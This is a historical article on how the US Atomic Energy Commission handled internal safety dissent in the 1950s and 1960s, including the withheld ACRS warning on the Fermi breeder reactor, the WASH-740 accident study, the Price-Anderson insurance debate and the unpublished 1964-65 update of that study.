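# Suppression of Internal Reactor Safety Dissent at the Atomic Energy Commission

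## The Atomic Energy Commission and how a reactor accident can happen

From 1947 to 1975, the United States Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) made the country's nuclear weapons, promoted civilian nuclear power and judged whether civilian reactors were safe. Scientists and engineers who worked for the AEC or advised it sometimes reached conclusions about reactor accidents that were awkward for an agency trying to build an industry. The best-known cases are an accident study that the AEC revised in 1964-65 but did not publish, and the 1972-73 hearings on whether emergency cooling systems would work. Critics have called the AEC's conduct suppression, but whether it was depends on who held which powers in the agency and what exactly the engineers feared.

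### One agency, two duties

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* put the production, ownership and use of fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that fuel bombs and reactors) under U.S. government control and created the AEC to run the programme. Five civilian commissioners, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, headed the AEC. Each commissioner, including the chairman, had one vote. A general manager ran the daily work.

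Most people in the programme worked for the AEC's contractors rather than for the AEC itself. Walker (1992), in *Containing the Atom*, counts about 6,700 AEC employees and some 135,000 contractor employees in 1952; by 1969 the figures were about 7,200 and 125,000. (The agency that inherited the AEC's regulatory work employed Walker as its historian and sponsored the book, though he writes that it placed no restrictions on him.) Contractors also ran the national laboratories. The company Union Carbide operated Oak Ridge in Tennessee, and groups of universities operated Argonne in Illinois and Brookhaven in New York. A scientist who calculated the effects of a reactor accident at one of these laboratories drew a salary from a company or university, but the AEC owned the laboratory and paid for the work.

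The 1946 law did not allow a private nuclear industry. By the early 1950s many in Washington wanted one, more because they feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would develop nuclear power first than because the country was short of electricity. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) quotes a commissioner, Thomas Murray, who warned in 1953 of a "nuclear power race". The following year Congress passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, which opened the technology to private firms. The act directed the AEC to encourage "widespread participation" in peaceful atomic energy "to the maximum extent consistent with" national security and the health and safety of the public. On paper, safety limited how far the AEC could promote nuclear power, but Congress let the same five commissioners who had to get reactors built decide where that limit lay.

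The AEC's commissioners worried about too much regulation at least as much as too little. One of them, Willard Libby, feared in 1955 that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

There were reasons to have one agency both promote and regulate nuclear power. Few people understood reactors in the 1950s, and two agencies would have competed for those experts. Promoters also had a reason to care about safety, since a serious accident could have destroyed the industry. But this incentive was weakened because officials thought a disaster very unlikely, while a delayed or costlier plant was a certain and immediate loss. Walker and Wellock conclude that the two duties proved incompatible within a single agency, and that the AEC gradually damaged its credibility on safety by giving priority to weapons and promotion.

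### Who could object, and who held the money

The regulatory staff's job was to review applications for reactor licences and find faults in them. The staff grew from 339 in 1964 to 540 in 1971, in an agency of about 7,000. From 1961 their director, a lawyer named Harold Price, reported directly to the commissioners rather than to the general manager, which gave the staff some distance from the people who developed reactors. In 1963 they also moved to a separate building, eighteen miles from headquarters. But this separation had drawbacks. The chairman, Glenn Seaborg, estimated in 1967 that the commissioners spent only about a sixth of their time on regulation, and Walker finds that other divisions saw an advantage in keeping the regulators "isolated, limited in size, and overburdened with work".

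The AEC licensed reactors in two steps. A utility first needed a construction permit and later an operating licence. To get the construction permit, it had to offer "reasonable assurance" that the plant would be safe, so construction could begin while technical questions were still open. The AEC held a public hearing on every construction permit, but its staff and the utility settled their differences beforehand and then appeared on the same side, so outsiders saw little of the argument between them.

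A second source of criticism was the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), made up of as many as fifteen outside experts, most of them from universities and laboratories. The commissioners appointed the members, but the ACRS chose its own chairman, set its own agenda and could disagree with the staff. After a dispute over a reactor in Michigan, Congress in 1957 made the committee permanent by law and required it to review every power plant application and publish its recommendations. The publication requirement did not cover more general concerns about reactors. Like the AEC, the committee's members wanted nuclear power to succeed, but in Walker's account they had a much smaller institutional stake in its rapid growth.

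The laboratory scientists ran the experiments and did the calculations. They often knew the most about a particular hazard but had the least formal say, since they neither granted licences nor decided which experiments to fund. The Division of Reactor Development mostly made those funding decisions. Its main task was to develop new reactors for ships, submarines and rockets, and later the fast breeder, which produces more fuel than it burns, but it also directed safety research. The regulatory staff needed the results of that research but learned of them largely through informal contacts, an arrangement that Clifford Beck, one of their senior officials, found "somewhat unsatisfactory".

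AEC staff and laboratories could write a report, but the commissioners who headed the agency could decide whether to publish it and how much attention to draw to it.

### The Joint Committee

An official who loses an argument inside an American agency can usually turn to Congress, where several committees compete for jurisdiction, but atomic energy had only the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. It had eighteen members, nine from each chamber. *9/11 Commission Recommendations* (Davis, 2004), a Congressional Research Service study of the committee, describes it as one of the most powerful in congressional history. All atomic energy bills went to it, and its senators held the hearings on nominees for commissioner. By 1963 it authorised the whole AEC budget. The law also required the AEC to keep the committee "fully and currently informed" of everything the agency did.

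It guarded that information closely. Senator Stuart Symington had served for years on the Senate Armed Services Committee, but according to a press report that Davis quotes, he did not know how many atomic weapons the military had until he joined the Joint Committee in 1971.

The committee wanted more reactors built sooner. In 1956 two of its members, Representative Chet Holifield and Senator Albert Gore, proposed a law ordering the AEC to build six nuclear plants of different designs, but the House narrowly defeated it. Holifield, who later chaired the committee, often complained about licensing rules that he thought held the industry back. But the committee also challenged the AEC. It demanded information that the agency preferred to withhold, and it was responsible for the requirement for public hearings on construction permits.

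Raising an unwelcome safety finding with Congress was awkward because the only legislators with full access to the subject had staked their careers on the success of atomic energy. The AEC also had no other committee to turn to for support when the Joint Committee pressed it to move faster.

### From fission to a melted core

Almost all the reactors in this history use ordinary water. Their fuel is uranium enriched to contain about 3 percent of the isotope uranium-235, up from the natural 0.7 percent. When a neutron strikes a uranium-235 nucleus, it can split the nucleus. This splitting, called fission, releases heat and more neutrons, which split more nuclei. Manufacturers form the uranium into small ceramic pellets and seal them in long metal tubes called cladding, usually made of a zirconium alloy. Thousands of these tubes stand together in a thick steel pressure vessel and make up the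 core.

Water flowing between the tubes slows the neutrons, which makes fission more efficient, and carries away the heat, which makes steam to drive a turbine. General Electric sold boiling-water reactors, in which the steam forms in the reactor vessel. Westinghouse sold pressurised-water reactors, in which high pressure keeps the water liquid and the steam forms in a second loop.

To stop the reactor, operators or automatic systems push control rods into the core. The rods contain boron or cadmium, which absorb neutrons, and fission ends within seconds. The heat does not. Each split nucleus leaves behind radioactive fragments, and these go on decaying and giving off energy whatever the rods do. The U.S. Department of Energy, in *Decay Heat* (1992), a chapter of a training handbook, gives this decay heat as roughly 7 percent of the earlier power immediately after shutdown. For a reactor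 that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, the sum is

3,000 × 0.07 = 210 megawatts.

That is enough to boil away about 90 kilograms of water every second after the reactor is shut down. The exact share depends on how hard and how long the reactor has been running. *Decay heat*, a glossary entry from BASE, the German federal office for nuclear waste, gives about 5 percent for the first seconds, or 150 megawatts in this example, which hardly changes the problem.

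Waiting does not solve the problem quickly either. According to the Department of Energy, decay heat falls to about 2 percent of full power within an hour (60 megawatts here) and to 1 percent within a day (30 megawatts). For a single radioactive substance, the heat after a time *t* is the starting heat multiplied by (1/2) raised to the power *t*/*T*, where *T* is the half-life. A drop from 7 to 2 percent in an hour corresponds to a half-life of about 33 minutes, but the next halving takes most of a day. This is because a core contains hundreds of radioactive substances, and after the short-lived ones have decayed, the long-lived ones keep producing enough heat that the core needs cooling for weeks.

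If a large pipe breaks in a running reactor, the hot, pressurized water rushes out as water and steam. Engineers call this a loss-of-coolant accident. The control rods go in and fission stops, but decay heat and heat already stored in the fuel raise the temperature of the cladding, in the worst case within seconds. The zirconium in the cladding begins to react with steam well below its melting point. The reaction adds more heat, makes the cladding brittle, and produces hydrogen, which can burn or explode. If the brittle tubes shatter, the core can lose the gaps that let water pass between them, and it becomes much harder to cool. If cooling still fails, the fuel melts.

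Designers relied on several safeguards to keep radioactivity from reaching the public. The emergency core cooling system (ECCS) sprays or injects water into the core, or floods it, to replace what has escaped, and must do so before the cladding fails. The containment, a steel and concrete structure as much as twenty storeys high, surrounds the reactor and is built to hold in any radioactivity the fuel releases. The last safeguard is distance from populated areas. The AEC had at first relied heavily on putting reactors far from towns, but utilities wanted them near their customers, and the closer the reactors came, the more safety depended on the equipment.

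Much of that equipment had never been through the kind of accident it was designed for. Nobody could break the main pipe of a commercial reactor to see what happened, so engineers relied on small experiments, calculations and what they called engineering judgement. Beck told the Joint Committee that no one expected a severe accident, but that no one could prove one would never happen. Most of the disputes that followed were between capable people who interpreted the same limited data differently. They rarely involved proof of danger that someone was hiding.

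### What "suppression" can mean

The word covers at least four different acts, and each leaves a different kind of trace.

An agency can withhold a document. This is the easiest act to prove once the files are open, because they contain a report that was never released to the public. The reasons may still be in dispute, since officials may think a report is alarming, premature, or wrong.

An agency can also shape a finding before the report is finished, by choosing who writes it, setting their starting assumptions or asking for changes to a draft. Minutes and successive drafts may show these steps, but they seldom prove suppression, because all reports are revised and some revisions make them more accurate.

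Withholding research money leaves less evidence of suppression, because an experiment that nobody funds produces no embarrassing result. But no agency can fund everything its scientists propose, so a small budget proves little by itself. It matters more whether the officials in charge knew which safety question was unresolved, and what they funded instead.

Finally, an agency or its contractor can penalise a dissenter by dismissing or transferring them, taking away an assignment, or privately warning them about their career prospects. Proving this requires evidence of motive as well as harm, because a manager can nearly always offer another explanation.

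The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 kept a category of legally secret information called Restricted Data, which covered the design of atomic weapons, the production of their materials and, unless the AEC had declassified it, the use of such materials to produce energy. An employee who knowingly gave Restricted Data to an unauthorised person faced a fine of up to $2,500, and anyone who passed it on in order to injure the United States could face life imprisonment or death. But Congress also denied the AEC any power to restrict information beyond what the law granted, and declared that free criticism was essential to scientific progress. These provisions limited the AEC's power to silence others but did not require it to publish its own drafts.

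Most of this history concerns administrative withholding, in which officials left an unclassified study unpublished or persuaded an adviser not to send a letter. An engineer who gave such a document to a journalist would not have been disclosing Restricted Data, and would have had more reason to fear damage to their career than prison.

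## 1956-1957: A withheld warning and the first accident study

The first public dispute over a withheld safety opinion at the AEC concerned a fast breeder reactor planned for Lagoona Beach on Lake Erie, about thirty miles from both Detroit and Toledo. The Power Reactor Development Company, a consortium led by Walker Cisler of the utility Detroit Edison, applied for a construction permit in January 1956. It planned to name the reactor after the physicist Enrico Fermi.

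Unlike the water-cooled plants that most utilities were considering, the Fermi reactor would have no water to slow its neutrons and would use liquid sodium to carry away heat. Sodium does this very well, but it can burn or explode when it meets air or water. The only American experience with such a reactor came from a small experimental breeder in Idaho, where part of the core had melted during a test in November 1955. According to *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984), a history that the AEC's regulatory successor also sponsored, the scientists knew the test might melt some fuel and had planned to shut the reactor down quickly. An operator misunderstood the signal and used the slower of two shutdown mechanisms. The chief scientist noticed and hit the faster one, but the whole event took two seconds and the core was already damaged.

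The Idaho reactor had shown a positive temperature coefficient, meaning that its chain reaction sped up as the core got hotter, which heated the core further. A reactor is more stable when the reaction slows as the core heats up, because it then partly regulates itself. Engineers later blamed fuel rods that bent as they warmed, but in the spring of 1956 nobody could rule out the same fault in the much larger reactor planned for Michigan.

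### What the committee wrote

The ACRS reviewed the application on 3 June 1956, and three days later its chairman, Rogers McCullough, sent its advice to the AEC's general manager, Kenneth Fields. The members knew of no facts or calculations showing that the reactor would be unsafe at Lagoona Beach, but they found "insufficient information available at this time" to give assurance that the company could run it there without endangering the public. They doubted that the missing information would be available before the planned start-up in 1959 or 1960 unless the AEC expanded its own research on fast reactors. Even with more research, they thought it "impossible to say" whether the information would be ready in time.

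In particular, the committee wanted a clear demonstration that the Fermi design could not have a positive coefficient as large as the one in Idaho. It also wanted experiments to show that the containment would survive if the core melted and the fuel collected into a mass that could restart the chain reaction. Finally, it wanted the AEC to put more effort into a second, larger breeder in Idaho and, if the containment experiments failed to give assurance, to turn that reactor into a true prototype of the Fermi plant. With this last request, the committee was criticizing the AEC's research as much as the company's design.

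The members were less united than the letter suggests. Harvey Brooks, a Harvard physicist who led the subcommittee on fast reactors, told AEC staff that he was about 95 percent confident that the experiments would give the assurance the committee wanted, while some colleagues were only 50 percent confident. Brooks was unsure whether the AEC should grant the permit. He thought the committee had a duty to take the most cautious view and leave the commissioners to decide how much risk the programme was worth. But he also wrote that new technologies always produce surprises, often in "matters of apparently trivial detail", and that only a prototype would reveal them.

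### Confidential to everyone but the company

The letter became public through a budget hearing. On 28 June the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a House appropriations subcommittee that he would attend the reactor's groundbreaking on 8 August, although the AEC had not yet decided on the permit. The next day Commissioner Thomas Murray read the ACRS's conclusions aloud to the same subcommittee. His immediate aim was to win back research money, because the subcommittee had cut the AEC's request from $55 million to $15 million. But he also told Senator Clinton Anderson, chairman of the Joint Committee, about the conclusions that day. Anderson later recalled that Murray thought the AEC meant to ignore the danger signs and grant the permit.

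Anderson demanded the full letter. At a meeting on 11 July, the other commissioners and their staff gave reasons for resisting. Fields feared a precedent that would damage the AEC's regulatory work and make companies doubt that it could keep their dealings private. Harold Price, the head of licensing, said that he had read the letter quite differently after talking to committee members, and that outsiders would misread it too. The AEC also argued that advisers would be less frank and independent if their advice became public during a review. It sent Anderson the letter with a request to treat it as "administratively confidential". He returned it and asked for a copy without conditions. Governor G. Mennen Williams of Michigan also asked for a copy, and Fields refused.

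These were reasonable arguments, and many governments protect internal advice for the same reasons. But they no longer held once the commissioners learned in October that Price had given the company a copy of the letter in mid-June. The company could read it and amend its application in response, while the AEC withheld it from the state whose residents would bear the risk. The commissioners released the letter on 9 October and told the Joint Committee that their request for confidentiality had been "a mistake".

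By then the commissioners had already granted the permit. Price's staff agreed with the ACRS that current information could not show that the reactor would be safe to operate. But they expected the problems to be solved during construction, and the company had promised to do many of the experiments the committee wanted. On 1 August McCullough told the commissioners that the committee's position had not changed. Commissioner Harold Vance admitted that the AEC would not ordinarily issue a construction permit until it was satisfied about safety, but said that waiting for that assurance "might delay a very important program". Three commissioners voted in favour, on the condition that the company resolve the safety questions before it received an operating licence. Murray voted against and asked that the press release mention the split vote, but the others declined.

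McCullough did not think that the AEC had defied the committee. A week later he told its members that the Commission had tied the permit to further research, and he called the result "temporarily a happy solution". The AEC acted on much of the warning, but withheld it from people who might have objected to starting construction before the research was complete.

### The unions go to court

On 31 August 1956, three unions with many members around Detroit and Toledo asked the AEC to suspend the permit and hold a hearing. Their motives were partly political. Organised labour and many Democrats wanted the government to build reactors itself, and Anderson had personally suggested to Walter Reuther, head of the automobile workers' union, that the union intervene. Joint Committee staff offered the unions informal technical help. But Reuther also supported nuclear power, and said the union would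 welcome the plant if a hearing showed it was safe.

The AEC granted the hearing but made it harder for the unions to find witnesses. On 14 December Price told AEC employees not to appear voluntarily for anyone except the agency. He warned its consultants that testifying might break conflict-of-interest laws and expose them to criminal prosecution. Fields narrowed the warning on 25 January, more than two weeks after the hearing had begun. According to Mazuzan and Walker, few experts would risk their careers in a field the AEC controlled, and none testified voluntarily for the unions. The unions' lawyer, Benjamin Sigal, instead cross-examined four ACRS members who had taken part in the June letter. All four stood by it, though they said research had since made progress.

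During the same hearing the AEC signed a contract to give the company up to $4.45 million in research and other help. The contract did not promise a licence, but the AEC was now judging a project it was also paying to support. The Joint Committee refused to authorise the money.

The commissioners upheld the permit, but in June 1960 a federal appeals court declared it illegal by two votes to one because the AEC had not properly found that the reactor could operate safely. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the unions by seven votes to two in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. Electricians* (1961), holding that the AEC could postpone a definitive finding on safety until it considered an operating licence. Justice William Douglas wrote in dissent that once a company has spent millions on a plant, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant". The court did not decide whether the reactor was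 safe, so its ruling did not resolve the committee's technical doubts.

### The fuel melts in 1966

The Fermi reactor started up in 1963. On 5 October 1966, as operators were raising its power, a loose piece of zirconium at the bottom of the reactor vessel blocked the flow of sodium to part of the core. Fuel in two assemblies partly melted. The operators shut the reactor down, nobody was hurt, and no dangerous amount of radioactivity reached the public. The plant did not run again until 1970 and closed for good in 1972.

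The accident differed from the one the ACRS had described, although it is often taken as proof that the committee was right. The chain reaction did not run away as it had in Idaho, the melted fuel did not collect into a mass that could restart it, and the containment was never tested in the way the members had worried about. The reactor was also running at a small fraction of its full power, so the mild outcome is weak evidence of what a blockage at full power would have done.

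Brooks's more general warning fits much better. Designers had added the zirconium as a safety measure, to protect the vessel if fuel melted, and a fault in this minor part caused the melting. A prototype at a remote site might have revealed the fault, though the same piece might not have come loose there.

### The first accident study

While the unions prepared their case, Congress was trying to determine how much damage a reactor could do, because utilities and manufacturers wanted protection against claims from a catastrophic accident before they built or ran large plants. Private insurers could offer about $60 million per plant, more than they had ever offered any industry, but nobody knew whether it was enough.

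In May 1956, Commissioner Willard Libby told the Joint Committee that if a reactor producing 100 megawatts of heat released all its radioactive material, it would cause $50 million to $200 million in property damage. A month later the AEC sent higher figures for the larger plants then on order, up to $900 million for one producing 200 megawatts of electricity. In July Anderson asked for a comprehensive study that explained its assumptions.

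The AEC gave the work to Brookhaven National Laboratory, where Kenneth Downes, an engineer and physicist, led it. The report went to Congress in March 1957 as *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, and soon became known by its document number, WASH-740. WASH-740 described a hypothetical but typical reactor that produced 500 megawatts of heat and stood about thirty miles from a major city. The reactor had run for 180 days, long enough to build up nearly its full stock of radioactive material. The report then calculated the harm from three hypothetical accidents of increasing severity under different weather conditions.

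| Accident | What escapes from the containment | Deaths | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contained | Nothing | None likely | None likely |
| Partial release | The most volatile substances, including iodine, and 1 percent of the strontium | 2 to 900 | 10 to 13,000 |
| Major release | Half of all the radioactive fission products | 0 to 3,400 | 0 to 43,000 |

Property damage in the major release ranged from $500,000 to about $7 billion. The famous figures of 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion are therefore the top of a wide range for the worst of the three accidents. WASH-740 used pessimistic values where there was uncertainty, but it did not treat its result as an upper limit, because an extreme combination of weather and other conditions could have been worse.

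The likelihood of such an accident was much harder to estimate. Reactors had not run long enough to provide statistics, and nobody could assign reliable failure rates to all the parts that might break, so the study relied on expert opinion. Some specialists refused to give numbers. Those who did put the chance of a major release outside the containment at between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per year for each reactor. The study warned that these numbers had "no demonstrable basis in fact".

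They nevertheless used the most pessimistic guess to work out the risk to an ordinary person. With 100 reactors, a chance of one in 100,000 means one major accident every thousand years on average. If each accident killed 3,000 people, the average would be

100 × 1/100,000 × 3,000 = 3 deaths a year.

For a population of about 150 million, that is a yearly risk of one in 50 million per person, compared with roughly one in 5,000 for car accidents. The comparison is reassuring only if the guess is roughly right. It also averages the deaths over many centuries, while a real accident would kill people in one place over a short time.

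### Too unlikely to fear and too costly to insure

The AEC used the study to support what became the Price-Anderson Act, named after Anderson and Representative Melvin Price (no relation to the AEC's Harold Price). Under the bill, a reactor owner would buy the private insurance available, and the government would pay up to $500 million in further claims. The same protection would extend to the companies that designed, built and supplied the plant.

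To get the bill passed, the AEC had to tell Congress that a catastrophe was extremely unlikely and also that it could be too expensive for private insurers to cover. Anderson questioned why the programme was needed if the AEC was taking such care. Senator Henry Jackson answered that a small chance of an accident did not mean small damages. He was right, and the AEC's two claims were consistent, because a company that can afford a tiny average loss each year can still go bankrupt if the whole loss comes at once.

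But the insurers were also unsure about the odds. In 1957 they quoted a premium of $250,000 a year for General Electric's Dresden plant, then under construction in Illinois. If the yearly chance of a major release was one in 100,000, a $60 million payout would cost an average of only $600 a year. The premium also had to cover smaller accidents and expenses, and the insurers promised to return much of it after ten years if losses stayed low. Even so, they did not base their prices on the experts' guesses. Representative Chet Holifield, the bill's main opponent, took the caution of these "hardheaded insurance companies" as evidence that the government was gambling with lives. He wanted reactors kept on isolated government sites until engineers knew more.

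The $500 million limit had no technical basis. James Ramey, the Joint Committee's staff director, had suggested it because it was halfway between zero and a billion. The AEC had originally asked for unlimited cover because it could not say how large the losses might be, and WASH-740 strengthened that argument. In the study's worst case, private insurance and the government's share together would have paid for 8 percent of the property damage. But the AEC had stopped pressing for unlimited cover in June 1956, when Vance told the Joint Committee that passing some bill that session mattered more than which one. In March 1957 General Electric put more pressure on the committee by warning that it would stop work at Dresden if no bill passed. Congress kept the limit but promised to consider further help after an accident.

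In 1957, the AEC had a reason to publish frightening numbers because they helped justify a law the industry needed. After the law passed, the numbers were still useful to the AEC's critics, and the AEC did not publish the revision it prepared in 1964-65.

Anderson used the AEC's need for the bill to settle the quarrel over the Fermi letter. His amendments made the ACRS permanent by law and required it to publish its advice, except for classified information, on applications to build or operate power plants and large test reactors. The AEC also had to hold a public hearing on every such application. Its officials had opposed these changes for months, arguing that they would cause delay and make advisers less candid, but gave way to save the insurance provisions. Holifield also proposed forbidding the AEC to license any reactor on which the ACRS reported adversely. The House rejected this by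 a large margin, so the commissioners could still overrule their advisers, as long as they did it in public.

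## 1964-1965: The accident study update that was not published

The Price-Anderson Act covered only reactors that the AEC licensed before 1 August 1967. In 1963 Jersey Central Power and Light, which was about to order a plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, asked whether a construction permit issued by that date would be enough, because the company did not expect to finish building until 1968. The AEC and the Joint Committee thought it would, and the AEC proposed a short amendment to remove any doubt.

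The coal industry used the amendment to attack the whole law. Coal producers, railways and the miners' union had formed the National Coal Policy Conference in 1959, partly to fight federal support for nuclear power. In March 1964 Representative John Saylor, who represented a coal-mining district in Pennsylvania, introduced a rival bill that would deny insurance to any plant without an operating licence by the deadline. He argued that if reactors were as safe as the AEC said, taxpayers had no reason to insure them.

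Chet Holifield called Saylor's bill a breach of faith with the companies, but he had opposed the insurance himself in 1957 and still had doubts about it. At a hearing on the amendment he asked, almost in passing, whether the AEC would update WASH-740 before it sought a longer extension. James Ramey, an AEC commissioner who had suggested the $500 million limit when he worked for the Joint Committee, answered "Yes, sir." Within months, as Walker recounts in *Containing the Atom*, AEC officials were trying to limit the damage their own study might do.

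### A worst case "that cannot be shown false"

The AEC organised the work as it had in 1957. The regulatory staff took responsibility for the report, and Brookhaven agreed in July 1964 to do the calculations and write a near-final draft, if possible within three months. Kenneth Downes again led the Brookhaven team, this time with ten scientists. Clifford Beck, the deputy director of regulation, again chaired the steering committee, whose ten members were mostly AEC officials. Beck was a physicist who had worked on uranium enrichment during the war and later ran the department that built the first research reactor at an American university. Commissioners relied on him to explain technical questions.

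The steering committee first met on 5 August. Its members wanted "a maximum degree of objectivity", but they also worried that too much pessimism could turn the public against nuclear power and that too little might look like a "white-wash". They did not yet know what the study would find, but some expected milder results than in 1957, because engineers had seven more years of experience and had designed better containments and emergency equipment.

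But reactors had also grown. The plant in the 1957 study produced 500 megawatts of heat, enough for 100 to 200 megawatts of electricity. Oyster Creek would produce 515 megawatts of electricity, and Connecticut Yankee 550. A larger core holds more radioactive material, so more can escape.

Downes's team made two choices that largely determined the outcome. It declined to estimate the likelihood of an accident, because it had neither the expertise nor reliable data, and it did not assume that the new safety equipment would work. Downes defined the worst accident as the most pessimistic one "that cannot be shown false", so anyone who wanted a lower figure had to prove that some failure was impossible. AEC officials pointed to recent experiments and improvements that might lower it, but Downes replied that these were unproven, made little difference or could themselves fail. A working containment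 would keep the radioactivity inside, but nobody could rule out a breach.

Several AEC officials saw no point in a new study on these terms. David Okrent, who represented the ACRS on the steering committee, thought they were unhappy with the results and were hoping someone else would "supply optimistic probabilities". Beck agreed with Okrent that the committee could not ignore results just because they were unpleasant.

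### What the model predicted

On 16 December 1964 Downes described the hypothetical accident to the steering committee. In a reactor producing 1,000 megawatts of electricity, the core melts and drops to the bottom of the pressure vessel, where the temperature passes 800 degrees Celsius within three hours. The emergency equipment fails and the containment has a large hole, so radioactive material escapes and the wind carries it away. Downes told the committee the contamination could cover an area the size of Pennsylvania.

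Brookhaven estimated that significant contamination would cover 10,000 to 100,000 square kilometres and that the damage would cost $17 billion. It planned to publish these detailed figures later. One of its earlier estimates had put deaths at up to 45,000.

| | 1957 study, worst case | 1964-65 update, worst case | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical output of the reactor | 100 to 200 megawatts | 1,000 megawatts | 5 to 10 times |
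| Deaths | 3,400 | 45,000 | 13 times |
| Damage | $7 billion | $17 billion | 2.4 times |

The Brookhaven experts also told the December meeting that the worst consequences would be forty to one hundred times worse than estimated in 1957, which is hard to reconcile with these increases. Walker reports that range and the $17 billion figure without explaining the difference, and does not specify what the experts were measuring.

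The experts may have meant the contaminated area, or the amount of radioactivity that would reach people. They cannot have meant money, because forty times $7 billion is $280 billion and a hundred times is $700 billion. Seaborg's journal for the first half of 1965 records that President Johnson's economic advisers expected the whole country to produce about $660 billion that year. The larger reactor alone would account for a factor of five to ten. The 1957 study had assumed that half the fission products escaped, so a complete release would raise this to twenty at most. The rest would have to come from other assumptions, such as how far the wind carried the material.

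Cost also rises more slowly than radioactivity, because heavier contamination adds no cost once a house is a total loss, and a cloud that travels further reaches farmland and forest as well as cities. The two figures could therefore both be right. But the $17 billion figure is better evidence of what the team concluded, because Brookhaven prepared it for publication, while the larger factor comes from a remark at a meeting.

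### One in 500, or one in a billion

Brookhaven would not estimate the likelihood of an accident, so Beck turned to the Planning Research Corporation, which was already developing methods of judging probability for the AEC. Its experts looked at the operating record of American reactors of all types, about 1,500 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). They were 95 percent certain that the chance of a catastrophe was no more than one in 500 per reactor-year.

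A standard calculation gives the same answer. Suppose that the chance of a catastrophe in any one reactor-year is *p*. The chance of getting through 1,500 reactor-years without one is then

(1 − *p*)^1,500.

The 95 percent limit is the value of *p* that makes this equal to 5 percent, because with any higher value such a clean record would be less likely than that. The solution is close to

*p* = 3/1,500 = 1/500.

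(The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, about −3.) If the true chance were one in 500, the record should have contained about three catastrophes, but it contained none.

One in 500 was therefore an upper limit, and the firm's experts believed the real chance was lower. They wrote that they would have "serious reservations" about reactors if it were that high. At that rate, 100 running reactors would have a catastrophe every five years on average.

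The firm also asked knowledgeable people for their judgement and derived what it called "quasi-probabilities" from their answers. The lowest was one in a billion, two million times below the ceiling. Bringing the 95 percent limit down to that level would take three billion reactor-years without a catastrophe. Even one in 100,000, the most pessimistic guess in the 1957 study, would take 300,000 reactor-years, or 100 reactors running safely for 3,000 years. The experts were reasoning from their knowledge of how reactors worked and may have been right, but the operating data could neither support nor refute their estimates.

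Beck included both numbers in the probability section he drafted for the update. He argued that better knowledge and equipment had made a catastrophe much less likely since 1957. But he also reported that plants had suffered hundreds of minor incidents in seven years. Some involved cracked or corroded parts, including pipes, valves and even pressure vessels, and might have become serious accidents. The AEC eventually withheld this frank summary by its senior technical regulator, along with Brookhaven's work.

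### The developers object

The strongest complaints inside the AEC came from the Division of Reactor Development. Stanley Szawlewicz, who headed its research and development branch, warned colleagues that opponents of nuclear plants, "including the coal lobby", would quote the worst case and ignore any statement about how improbable it was. He wanted Brookhaven to study "reasonable accidents" instead, which were less severe than the worst case but which most experts would still consider incredible.

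William Cottrell, who coordinated safety research at Oak Ridge, had a more technical objection. His laboratory had measured how much radioactive material escapes from damaged fuel, and he thought that using its results would significantly reduce the predicted harm. He was disappointed that Brookhaven had left them out. In his letter to Downes, he also said that people would misinterpret the study and that it would be "quite detrimental" to the benefits of nuclear science.

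Officials from the division and safety experts from Oak Ridge and the AEC's Idaho test station agreed informally to press the steering committee for more "reasonable" assumptions and to look for data that would make the results less severe. Neither effort worked. Downes told the December meeting that he knew of no data, including the latest experiments, that substantially reduced the consequences. The steering committee never seriously considered Szawlewicz's milder accident, which would have been an obvious departure from the 1957 study. Brookhaven's calculation stood, and from then on the argument was over how much of it to publish.

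### Too alarming to publish, too useful to drop

The AEC needed a worst-case estimate to justify renewing the Price-Anderson Act. If Brookhaven had assumed that the containment worked, the study would have shown little harm outside the plant, and Congress might have asked why the industry needed government insurance. But assuming that everything failed would have given the coal lobby and local opponents frightening new numbers.

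Brookhaven had already decided to leave out deaths and injuries, which its scientists considered too uncertain and too likely to provoke an emotional reaction. On 16 December Beck suggested going further by splitting the study in two. A summary of fifteen to twenty pages would say, without giving figures, that the worst accident would be more severe than the 1957 study had found. A technical report with the data and calculations would follow several months later and would not mention insurance.

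Beck denied that he wanted to hide anything and insisted that the AEC should make both reports public. But he also said that Congress would probably renew the law if it heard only that there was no reason to lower the old estimates. Under his plan, legislators could vote on the insurance without seeing the size of the possible loss. Some AEC and Brookhaven staff seemed uneasy, though they agreed to try the plan.

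By late January 1965 Brookhaven had finished its draft of the summary. The scientists listed their assumptions and described how the accident could happen, but gave no damage figures. They wrote that they had found "no reason to believe" that damage would be lower than in 1957, and that it could conceivably be "substantially greater". Walker considers this so understated that it was misleading, since the same scientists were preparing to report a loss of $17 billion.

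### The industry reads the drafts

Beck sent the drafts to a reactor safety committee of the Atomic Industrial Forum, the nuclear industry's trade association. He asked whether the study had missed any important data, and outside review could have improved it. But he also asked whether the AEC should publish the results in detail or only in summary, a policy question in which the companies had an obvious interest.

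At a meeting in January, the committee's chairman, Harold Vann, asked whether the findings meant that utilities should stop building reactors. Downes said they did not, but they did mean that "complete reliance must be placed on engineered safeguards", the equipment that was supposed to cool the core and contain the radioactivity. The study's most practical conclusion was probably that, with reactors this large, the public's protection depended on whether that equipment would work.

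The committee proposed reducing the study to a few phrases saying that an accident in which all the safeguards failed would be "considerably worse" than the 1957 study had estimated. Beck thought this was impossible because too many people knew how much work Brookhaven had done. Vann then wrote to him, proposing instead that other experts check the drafts and that the AEC meanwhile send the Joint Committee a short statement that the update was unfinished. Vann also questioned the purpose of a report whose assumptions were so far from reality that its results were "meaningless". In February, many people at a meeting of the American Nuclear Society, the engineers' professional body, wanted the AEC to abandon the update. They complained that people usually quoted the 1957 study out of context.

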